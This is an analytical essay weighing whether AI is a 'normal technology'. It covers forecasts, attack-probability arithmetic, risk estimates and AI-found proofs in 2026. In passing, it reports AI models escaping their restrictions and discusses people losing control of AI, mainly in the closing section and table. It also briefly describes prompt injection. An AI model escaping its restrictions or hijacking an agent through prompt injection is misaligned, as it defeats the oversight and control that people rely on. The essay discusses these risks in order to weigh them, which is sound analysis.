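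Catastrophe may not require very capable AI, which is a problem for the capability version. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the alarm was false. The system was primitive by today's standards, but it was dangerous because people based decisions on it. A mediocre AI system used in the same way could be just as dangerous. A defender of the capability version could reply that this risk comes from nuclear weapons, which long predate modern AI, and so is within the range of earlier technologies. That is a fair reply, but careless use of AI could still increase the risk.

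Limits on AI's benefits are most likely to also limit harms that build up gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is normal technology, risks such as growing inequality, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and the erosion of democracy matter far more than catastrophic ones. These harms come from many people and organizations using AI to advance their own interests, so slow uptake would usually slow the harms too. It would do much less to limit the disasters that Narayanan and Kapoor's critics fear.

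### Chains of steps and repeated attempts

Arithmetic shows how harm could be likely even when benefit is not. Suppose a hospital group must complete ten steps before AI improves its care, such as connecting the AI to patient records, training staff and changing its insurance. If each step independently has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If an attack works only one time in a thousand but is attempted 1,000 times independently, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A successful attack is therefore more likely than the improvement in care, even though each attempt is almost certain to fail.

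This comparison leaves out that attacks are also chains of steps. To steal from a company by email, an attacker may have to gather personal information, choose targets, write convincing messages and then use the stolen passwords. A biological attack takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information.

However, an attack that requires a chain of steps can still do harm. An attack with ten steps that each have an even chance of success works one time in 1,024, so the one-in-a-thousand figure could already describe a long and difficult chain. If AI made two of those steps certain, the chance of success would rise to one in 256, and 1,000 attempts would produce at least one success about 98% of the time.

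Defenders can use the same multiplication. If they halved the attacker's chances at two of the other steps, the odds would return to one in 1,024. This is a good argument for Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to screen DNA orders and track dangerous materials, since a defense at one step can make up for AI's help at another.

The attempts aren't independent either. Perhaps there is a 90% chance that existing defenses would stop every attempt and a 10% chance that they have a flaw that lets one attempt in 100 through. Each attempt still has a one-in-a-thousand chance on average, but the probability of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is about 10%, rather than the 63% it would be if the attempts were independent. If the flaw exists, however, about ten of those attempts succeed. Dependence between attempts can therefore make a disaster less likely but more severe if it happens.

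A thousand attempts is realistic for fraud but not for biological weapons, which very few people have ever tried to make. If there are only ten attempts, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1%. People generally attempt the least damaging kinds of attack most often.

Like attacks, beneficial projects can be tried many times. If ten hospital groups each had a 35% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 99% of the time, and the others could copy it. But catastrophe may require far fewer successes than transformation. One hospital group's success hardly affects GDP, and growth of 30% a year would require typical users to succeed with AI across most of the economy, including the parts that hold back the rest. A single malicious or reckless user might cause a catastrophe if the damage could spread by itself, as an infectious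 disease does.

### Thompson's disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor

In May 2026, Thompson called Narayanan and Kapoor's essay one of the best and wisest pieces of writing about AI and agreed that the economic evidence mostly fits it. But Thompson rejected their case on safety and asked what would follow if the essay were wrong. Thompson worries partly about recursive self-improvement, writing that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". Thompson cites an estimate by Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, that there is a 60% chance of reaching recursive self-improvement by 2028.

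The other part, as Narayanan and Kapoor describe it in their Knight First Amendment Institute reply, is about cyberattacks, biological weapons and dangerous abilities that surprise even their developers. They quote Thompson as finding it understandable to treat AI as "abnormal" and keep companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Thompson then concludes that AI is abnormal, which Narayanan and Kapoor read as implied support for extraordinary government intervention.

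Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the two halves of the view rest on different arguments. Their forecast about jobs depends on how fast AI diffuses, while their view of misuse depends on the offense-defense balance and on how well society builds resilience. They therefore don't rely on slow adoption to protect anyone from an attacker, and in effect they reject the premise that catastrophe requires wide use, at least for misuse.

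Much of their reply is about the downsides of such intervention. Because Thompson leaves the details vague, they propose their own criteria. An intervention is more extraordinary if it responds to harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. Stopping a company from releasing a model because criminals might misuse it would meet at least the first two criteria.

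They also give examples of governments overreaching. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a US Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions on the internet. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and later administrations rolled back these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

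These examples show that governments can misjudge a new technology, and that restrictions may prevent benefits nobody has foreseen. They are weaker evidence about the worst risks from AI, because a bomb can't spread from one country to the next as a pathogen can. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention a counterexample, in which Americans came to accept greater government powers of surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

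In a 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that someone could coherently accept their economic argument without their safety argument. But they also warned that people who combine their worldview with that of *AI 2027* risk producing an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They added that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale".

These statements are compatible because their two arguments share a few premises, notably that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible. A person can accept all these premises and still worry about criminals with better tools. But anyone who worries about a self-improving superintelligence has to reject the premise about superintelligence, which the economic forecast also depends on. They then have to explain why a superintelligence wouldn't speed up the economy too. One possible answer is that it could do terrible damage within months,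 before companies had time to reorganize. But if it didn't, growth might still accelerate later, so this worry fits badly with a confident forecast of slow growth. Thompson raises both worries, but only the one about misuse combines easily with Narayanan and Kapoor's economics.

Because the two arguments are largely separate, a person needs good reasons for each. Someone who was 80% confident in the economic forecast and 80% confident in the safety forecast would be only 64% confident in both if the forecasts were independent. Their shared premises make them more likely to be right or wrong together, which would raise that figure, but to no more than 80%.

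### What a median forecast leaves out

Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they see as the median outcome without giving probabilities. They explain why in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, from July 2024. They argue that a forecaster can try to convince a skeptic with similar past events, a reliable model of what would cause the event, or personal judgment. Astronomers, for example, have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and understand the physics well enough to estimate how often large ones occur. Extinction caused by AI has no close precedents and no reliable model, so forecasters can only offer their judgment.

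People differ widely on how likely AI is to cause human extinction. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade one another. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave almost zero.

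A forecaster's record on other questions may not help much in judging whether they exaggerate small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event. The first reports it, and the second does too but never gives a number below 1%, so would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet if the two answered different sets of questions, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the first was better, even under a scoring rule that punishes errors about rare events quite heavily. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect such exaggeration from a track record.

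That conclusion is too strong, because most of the difficulty comes from giving the forecasters different questions. If both answered the same questions, and the true probabilities were spread evenly between zero and 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough under the same scoring rule. But those questions would be about ordinary rare events, and skill at forecasting them might not extend to forecasting human extinction.

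Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because people who already believe AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. They put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict AI. In their view, a democratic government shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

A product manager at Metaculus responded in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities are useful even when an event has no clear precedent. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They raised this to 45% by January 28 and to 70% on February 11, while news outlets were still publishing contradictory predictions. Russia invaded on February 24. The example is good support for forecasting wars, but Narayanan and Kapoor already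 accept that forecasters can show skill at geopolitics. More importantly, a government can't avoid making a judgment by refusing to use numbers. If it decides against restricting AI, it is acting as though the risk is low enough to accept.

A reader made a similar objection in a comment on the AI as Normal Technology essay. The reader asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk if the risk is so uncertain. They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. The reader pointed out that a policy should also help if the risk is high. A rule that favors precautions with little downside will leave out any policy that would be wasteful at a risk of 0.1% but essential at 30%.

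When uncertainty is this wide, the median can be far below the average. Someone might think there is a 90% chance that the true risk of catastrophe is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 30%. The median is then 0.1%, but the average is about 3.1%. Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that averages are misleading when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Bates estimates the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% and thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. The median may well better describe the world we probably live in, but the average is more useful for deciding how much to spend on precautions. People insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen for the same reason.

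The record of harm so far can't show which possibility is true. titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend line based on deaths from AI would describe only current systems.

### A forecast that depends on people taking advice

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast catastrophic misalignment with nuclear war. They think research might show that the true risk of catastrophic misalignment is zero, whereas the risk of nuclear war depends on how the future unfolds. But they also emphasize that AI's effects depend on human choices. If people can keep control of AI only by making good decisions over the next 20 years, no research done today can establish that they will make them. In this respect, the risk of losing control seems similar to the risk of nuclear war.

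Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their guide that AI as normal technology is "as much a prescription as a prediction". But "AI will stay under human control" can mean that people will keep control, that they could with the right policies, or that they should. Evidence that good methods of control exist supports the claim that people could keep control, but forecasting that they will also requires evidence that they will use those methods.

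Narayanan and Kapoor give some reason to expect that limits on benefit will also limit harm. They predict that market forces will keep people in charge, because poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good business. They also describe letting AI carry out larger tasks from end to end as an "ever-present temptation", but expect the resulting safety risks to act as a natural check on it. This seems likely to work where mistakes are frequent and hurt the company, but less likely where an AI performs well for years and then fails badly once.

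In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan describes strong pressures to give up control. AI companies want people to hand tasks to agents without following how the agents do them, and he thinks this would gradually lead people to lose control. He spends about ten hours a week learning new topics and ways of working with AI, partly to avoid depending on it too much. He also sees a strong temptation among AI researchers to automate peer review, which he thinks would give AI systems control over the direction of research. AI researchers understand the technology unusually well, so if they struggle to resist these pressures, an overworked insurance office will probably find it harder.

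What people will do can fall far short of what they could do. If control had a 1% chance of failing with good policies and a 10% chance without them, and governments and companies had an even chance of adopting them, the overall chance of failure would be 5.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor have a low opinion of the American government's record on resilience, which is a reason not to assume that good policies will be adopted.

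Their advice also depends on their forecast. They recommend promoting competition, including through open releases of models, and making AI widely available for defense, but they acknowledge that these policies could make a superintelligent AI harder to control if one turned out to be possible. They suggest that governments proceed cautiously and prepare to change course. That is reasonable for most policies, but an open release cannot be reversed once people around the world have downloaded the model's weights.

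### Which combinations are consistent

Most of the positions in this debate are consistent, but they differ in what a person has to defend in order to hold them.

| Position | Consistent? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI stays mediocre, so its benefits and dangers are both modest | Yes | AI must stop improving before it becomes extremely capable, and people must not rely on weak systems where one error could be catastrophic |
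| AI may become extremely capable, but slow adoption keeps both its benefits and dangers modest | Yes, but implausible | A few attackers, laboratories or armed forces must be unable to cause a catastrophe before most organizations have adapted |
| Slow adoption keeps the benefits modest, while control and defense keep the dangers modest (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Yes | Two largely separate forecasts must both be right, and people must put the controls and defenses in place |
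| Slow adoption keeps the benefits modest, but the dangers are large (close to Thompson) | Yes | Attackers must gain more than defenders can make up for, or a superintelligence must do its damage before it transforms the economy |
| The benefits will probably be modest, and nobody can estimate the dangers | Yes | It requires the least evidence, but gives no grounds for calling the dangers modest |

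It would be inconsistent to hold that nobody can estimate the risk of catastrophe and also that the risk is too small to justify burdensome precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor can avoid this contradiction because much of their case against restricting AI is that restrictions would be hard to enforce, concentrate power and weaken other defenses. That argument doesn't depend on a low estimate of the risk. But if restrictions would reduce the danger at all, the case for them grows stronger as the risk rises. To oppose restrictions whatever the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to show that restrictions make a catastrophe more likely, which requires comparing the chances of catastrophe with and without them.

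## What rapid capability gains would show

Several of these positions are consistent, so choosing among them requires evidence. The weight of an observation depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if one view is true divided by its probability if the rival view is true. Here the rival to the modest-impact view is the view that AI will bring a transformative benefit, a catastrophe or both.

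Suppose someone puts the odds at 3 to 1 in favor of the modest-impact view, or 75% confidence. Then something happens that was three times as likely on the rival view. The odds fall to even, and confidence drops to 50%. If the event had been equally likely on both views, the odds would have stayed at 3 to 1. Even an astonishing event gives no reason to prefer either view if it had a 2% chance on both.

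### How much a breakthrough should count

Rapid gains are strong evidence against the capability version. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that in 2021 OpenAI's researchers were delighted when a model scored 55% on a test of simple arithmetic problems, on which children aged nine to 12 had scored 60%. Someone who expected AI to level off soon afterwards would have given it almost no chance of producing the proofs it did in 2026.

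Narayanan and Kapoor, who defend the diffusion version, think that neither a breakthrough nor a disappointment like GPT-5 should change anyone's mind. In their guide, they questioned how good people's evidence was if one product update changed their view of where AI was heading. They also thought GPT-5 had largely done what OpenAI intended, since its automatic model selection led many more people to use the reasoning models.

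They have a point, but most people aren't sure which version is right. A breakthrough can then lower their total confidence in the modest-impact view while slightly raising their confidence in the diffusion version, as these invented figures illustrate.

| | Confidence before | Chance of the breakthrough on this view | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability version | 25% | 10% | 7% |
| Diffusion version | 50% | 40% | 53% |
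| Rival view | 25% | 60% | 40% |

The modest-impact view as a whole falls from 75% to 60%, mostly because the capability version has nearly collapsed.

A breakthrough can also count against the diffusion version directly. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view wouldn't survive the arrival of strong AGI within a decade. Suppose someone gives that a 20% chance, then sees a result that is twice as likely if strong AGI will arrive in that time as if it won't. The chance rises to 33%, so the most confidence that person can have in the diffusion version falls from 80% to 67%. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right only about breakthroughs that leave the prospects for strong AGI unchanged. A higher benchmark score may leave them unchanged, but an AI that could learn a new job as quickly as a person would raise them.

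They partly accept this, acknowledging in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They also plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early warning system for abilities that could transform particular fields. They write that if AI reached those thresholds, it would "much more acutely stress" their claims about the barriers to both benefits and risks.

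### Whether anything could refute the view

These answers invite the charge that the view is unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would count against it. Its proponents can say that little will happen if AI is weak, and that society will take decades to adapt if AI is brilliant. About sudden change, Narayanan said only that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity.

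The charge is fair against the core of the thesis, the "very weak claim" about deployment and human influence, which would hold in almost any imaginable future. But the forecasts that Narayanan and Kapoor base on it can fail. If US growth reached 10% a year in 2031 and stayed there, the forecast of gradual change would be wrong. The exception for discontinuities wouldn't change that, because the forecast denies that a sudden transformation will happen. One could reasonably say afterwards that the framework had been useful until then, but not that the forecast had been right. Some predictions can also be tested soon. When members of the *AI 2027* team asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would look pretty much like 2025.

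In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025), Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra discussed how to test such broad claims. Cotra was then an adviser at Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research. Narayanan argued that a worldview is testable but too broad for the yes-or-no questions used in forecasting tournaments. He would rather gather data on many indicators where two worldviews differ and let people judge which fits better.

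This is a sensible way to compare broad theories, but most of the people making the comparison will already hold one of them. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves observe that each side in the dispute over how fast AI is spreading seems to grow more certain as evidence comes in. The same data can't favor both sides, so at least one must be misjudging how likely the data would be if the other were right. It would be easier to tell which if both had written down their expectations beforehand.

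### Signs that Narayanan named in advance

The same conversation comes close to such a record. Cotra suggested most of the observations in this table, and Narayanan said how much each would matter.

| Observation | Narayanan's answer in April 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A fairly general assistant works out of the box in 2025 or 2026 | It would significantly change his evaluation | Close, but not clearly met |
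| Skills learned in games or simulations carry over to open-ended tasks | It would count strongly against his claim that the outside world limits the speed of progress | Hard to judge, because companies disclose little about training |
| An agent is reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, even if it is slow and expensive | It would be very convincing, because costs soon fall | No clear demonstration, and reliability rose only slightly in Princeton's tests |
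| Cyberattackers gain on defenders as AI improves | It would suggest a level of capability at which to consider slowing down | Unsettled, though he and Kapoor now say AI might upset the balance |
| AI companies give their own systems broad authority over teams, purchases and money | It would substantially change his views | Not publicly reported, though agents do a growing share of research tasks |

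A capable AI assistant is the sign with the clearest deadline. Cotra described one that could send emails and book flights well enough that Narayanan would want to use it, which he said would be a big shift. He recalled that when GPT-4 came out in 2023, everyone expected such agents within a week, but developers then ran into about half a dozen barriers, including unreliability, cost and prompt injection (instructions hidden in a web page or email that hijack an agent). If developers overcame all of these in a year or two, even for one application, he would want to understand how.

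By late November 2026, Zvi thought agents were starting to be helpful on balance for ordinary consumers, and reported that shopping through agents had grown 80-fold in three months. But this growth started from a tiny base. If agents had made one purchase in 100,000, an 80-fold rise would still leave them making fewer than one in 1,000. In October, Zvi quoted Nicolas Bustamante, who had found that even friends who paid for AI had never heard of an agent that could check them in for a flight.

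The assistant Cotra described could exist even if few people use it. But Narayanan expected that many people, himself included, would use one. So low use means either that the assistants still aren't good enough or that people are slow to adopt a good one. Slow adoption would support what he says about diffusion. Narayanan could settle part of the question by saying whether he now uses one. The exact deadline shouldn't matter much, since an assistant that became good enough in mid-2027 would be almost as strong evidence as one that did so this month.

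Cotra also suggested a different reason why agents are unreliable. They may lack only one or two general abilities, such as noticing their own mistakes and learning from a few examples. If so, gaining those abilities could quickly make agents more reliable across many tasks, and developers may not need to work on each improvement separately. Narayanan thought slow improvement most likely but agreed that it wasn't logically required. In Princeton's tests, agents were barely better than chance at telling which tasks they had got wrong. A sudden jump in that ability would therefore be more informative than another benchmark record.

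### What both sides agreed on in November 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor's joint statement with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, published in Asterisk, contains more predictions, but the two sides share nearly all of them. It grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where people from both sides spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Most of what happens before 2029 should therefore change few people's views.

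The *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor both expected AI to largely solve many of the benchmarks that were hard in 2025. It has already done so, which favors neither side. Both also said they wouldn't be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. The *AI 2027* team thinks developers will probably fix such failures within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer.

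Both sides also expected that strong AGI probably wouldn't arrive before 2029. The *AI 2027* team's median dates were 2030, 2033 and 2035. So its absence at the end of 2028 would be only weak evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor, but its absence in 2036 would be much stronger.

The shared prediction that has held up worst is that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Whether it has already failed depends on whether mathematics counts as science.

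### The mathematics of 2026

In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan discussed famous "Eureka moments", in which a scientist finds a surprising connection between seemingly unrelated fields. He said language models "seem to be nowhere close to that", though he allowed that there might be a few counterexamples in narrow areas of mathematics. He described his explanations as hypotheses that needed testing.

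On September 8, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof, found by an internal system, that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts after asking a model to attempt about 4,000 open problems. Zvi (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that most of the results came from a single prompt and that solutions took an average of about three hours of computing. Even if every manuscript solved a separate problem, the model failed on more than four fifths of the problems, but it solved 90 of the 500 most important open problems on one list.

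Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes further results that OpenAI announced on October 26. One refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the size of the problem. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of simple logical conditions can all hold at once. Computer scientists had assumed the hypothesis was true and based many other results on it.

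In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that the complexity classes VP and VNP differ. A December 3 article in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* covered the proofs, which concern the permanent, a number calculated from a grid of numbers much like the determinant but without the minus signs. Computers can calculate determinants efficiently, but the proofs show that no method using a polynomial number of additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent.

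The most famous result came on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given number.

### Whether the proofs were creative leaps

The first of these proofs is fairly weak evidence against Narayanan's remark. Mathematicians were already closing in on Navier–Stokes, and Martin Hairer, a leading expert, said everyone agreed that it would be the next Millennium problem to be solved, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Scientific American reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster insisted the key ideas belonged to two human researchers, Martínez-Zoroa and Córdoba. OpenAI's proof also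 relied on an outside force acting on the fluid, and it was unclear whether anyone could extend it to a fluid without one. About ten weeks later, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved the result without an outside force, with a great deal of help from AI.

The Riemann proof is much harder to reconcile with the remark. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that he was fairly sure a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two previously unconnected areas. The second is almost exactly what Narayanan meant by a Eureka moment.

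Zvi reproduces Alpöge's account of how they found the proof in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had steered the work towards combining two very different ideas that already worked together in a simpler setting, and then Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Mathematicians had long ago used multiplicity, the number of times a root repeats, to prove a related statement about polynomials, but ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Claude suggested imitating multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to a million, the chain would have about 1,000 links.

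That looks like a creative leap, although a person set it up and the account comes from an Anthropic employee. Narayanan's remark therefore seems to have been wrong about mathematics within about four months. In August, The Algorithmic Bridge quoted OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company's Astra model wasn't building new branches of mathematics, but that is a stricter standard, which very few human mathematicians have met.

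Experts also misjudged how fast AI was improving. In August, Schneier called AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians" in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*. In October, Tao didn't expect a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before 2050, according to *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* in The New Indian Express. Superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

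Since the result surprised people with many views of AI, its likelihood ratio is smaller than the shock might suggest. If holders of the modest-impact view had given it a 5% chance and their opponents 15%, the ratio would be 3 to 1 in the opponents' favor, but nobody recorded such figures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that AI could cause extinction, argues that the Riemann hypothesis deserves special weight because people had named it in advance as a warning sign. This answers the suspicion that AI companies solved only the famous problems that turned out to be easy. But the best-known earlier mention, in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, was a story about an AI that converts the solar system into computers to prove the hypothesis. The story illustrates how a harmless goal could lead to disaster, and doesn't imply that any AI able to find the proof would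 be dangerous.

Counting each proof as separate evidence would also be wrong. If the proofs on Navier–Stokes, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, VP and VNP, and the Riemann hypothesis were each twice as likely on the rival view, multiplying the ratios would shift the odds by a factor of 16. But the same improvement in AI models probably led to all four, so after the first proof, the others became less surprising on either view.

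### The reply that proofs are easy to check

Mathematics may be a special case because proofs can be verified. A program such as Lean can check every step of a proof written in its language, whereas correctness is less clear-cut in creative work and ethical questions, as TechSpot notes. The day after OpenAI's October release, Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) that the system could be a legitimate step toward AGI, or just a clever use of Lean in a verifiable field "with no generality whatsoever". He thought outsiders couldn't tell which, because OpenAI had disclosed so little about its methods.

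Narayanan had made the same distinction in July, before the proofs appeared, so it wasn't made up to explain them. But he had also called creativity "the epitome of an unverifiable task", and the Riemann proof weakens that part of his argument. Nobody can reliably score creativity itself, but a computer can check a proof that took creativity to find. Training on results that are easy to check may therefore also produce creative methods. If so, the limit applies to work whose results are hard to check, a much smaller category than all creative work.

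Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that the more a field depends on experiment rather than deduction, the harder it is for AI to take over. It mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) without arriving at a realistic quantum theory of gravity. *Understanding AI* similarly suggests that AI might be able to solve the toughest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

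Yudkowsky replies that the methods behind the proofs should work for "anything you can definitely test", which includes much of the work of improving AI. This is the most important way the proofs could bear on the diffusion version, since faster AI research might lead to strong AGI. But AI can still do poorly on tasks that are easy to test, as the agents did in Epoch AI's experiment. That experiment may already understate what AI can do, though, because OpenAI described the model that solved Navier–Stokes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, the strongest OpenAI model Epoch AI had tried.

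Checking isn't fully automatic even in mathematics. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

### What the proofs have changed so far

The proofs have had little practical effect, as one would expect from the diffusion version. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical implications of any of the October results. One of them is a method for multiplying matrices in which the number of operations grows with the 2.25th power of the matrices' size, compared with the third power for the method taught in school. Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the computing that AI requires, so a practical version could be extremely valuable, but nobody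 has yet found a case where the new method is actually faster. Aaronson expects the ideas to become useful eventually, once mathematicians understand them.

Human understanding of the proofs has come slowly. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. Tao said of the Riemann proof that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically". This fits Narayanan's prediction, also in his July talk, that science would need new tools and specialized roles for recovering human understanding from AI's solutions. But AI can help with that too. Anthropic used Claude to cut the Riemann proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000, and some leading mathematicians have begun to understand it.

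Little practical effect after a few weeks is only weak evidence for this view, because new mathematics rarely has quick uses and the rival view doesn't imply that it would. It does illustrate Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a huge gain in capability can leave most people's lives unchanged for a while.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't appear to have published a response to the autumn proofs. Their list of their most important work includes no essays after August 2026. They could consistently say that the proofs concern verifiable tasks and that the barriers to using AI remain. But they would need to revise the July remark about creative leaps, and perhaps the prediction that AI wouldn't independently discover new science by early 2029. OpenAI's October results came close to independent discovery, although people chose the problems. If mathematics counts as science, the prediction failed more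 than two years before its deadline. Both sides signed the statement containing it, but the *AI 2027* authors agreed with that part "only barely", so its failure would count somewhat more against Narayanan and Kapoor.

### Observations to watch

The most useful evidence concerns near-term outcomes that would differ depending on whether the modest-impact view or its rival is right. Economic growth can't yet distinguish the two. Cotra worries that AI companies will use their systems mainly to speed up their own research, so that the rest of the world sees little change until very late. Slow growth in 2027 would be about as consistent with that scenario as with the modest-impact view. Gains in AI's judgment and reliability should give earlier warning, because AI would probably need both before it could take over the work of adapting to AI.

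Some alarming events are also weaker evidence against the view than they look. Narayanan said in 2025 that people should assume every model can escape and copy itself, and that safety shouldn't depend on this being difficult, so a model that escapes its restrictions doesn't contradict his view. Defenses that kept failing after people had repaired them would count against it much more.

| What to observe | Capability version predicts | Diffusion version predicts | Reading in December 2026 | What would count against the view |
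|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Progress levels off well below expert ability | Large gains, but no strong AGI within a decade | AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis and solved many other open problems | The capability version is already in serious trouble; AI that learns new jobs as well as top humans would refute the diffusion version |
| Judgment | AI stays poor at choosing questions and methods | Slow improvement where results are hard to check | Reviewers clearly rejected two papers that agents wrote alone, but some OpenAI researchers credit agents with ideas | Agents regularly turn open questions into good research without help |
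| Reliability | Frequent errors persist | Improvement takes many years | Slight improvement over 24 months of Princeton's tests | People can safely let a general assistant handle bookings and payments unchecked |
| Uptake | AI remains useful only for minor tasks | Individuals start quickly, but organizations take decades to adapt | A quarter of US consumers use AI daily, while few organizations have reorganized around it | Several large industries rebuild their work around AI within five years |
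| Growth | Close to the recent trend | A gradual rise, as with electricity | US output grew about 2.2% over the latest four quarters | Growth above 6% a year by 2030 would be a strong warning, and sustained growth of 10% would refute the view |
| Harm | Ordinary accidents and crimes involving weak systems | More serious incidents, which people contain | Models have escaped restrictions and found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, without a catastrophe | Attackers gain a lasting advantage, or control keeps failing after repairs |
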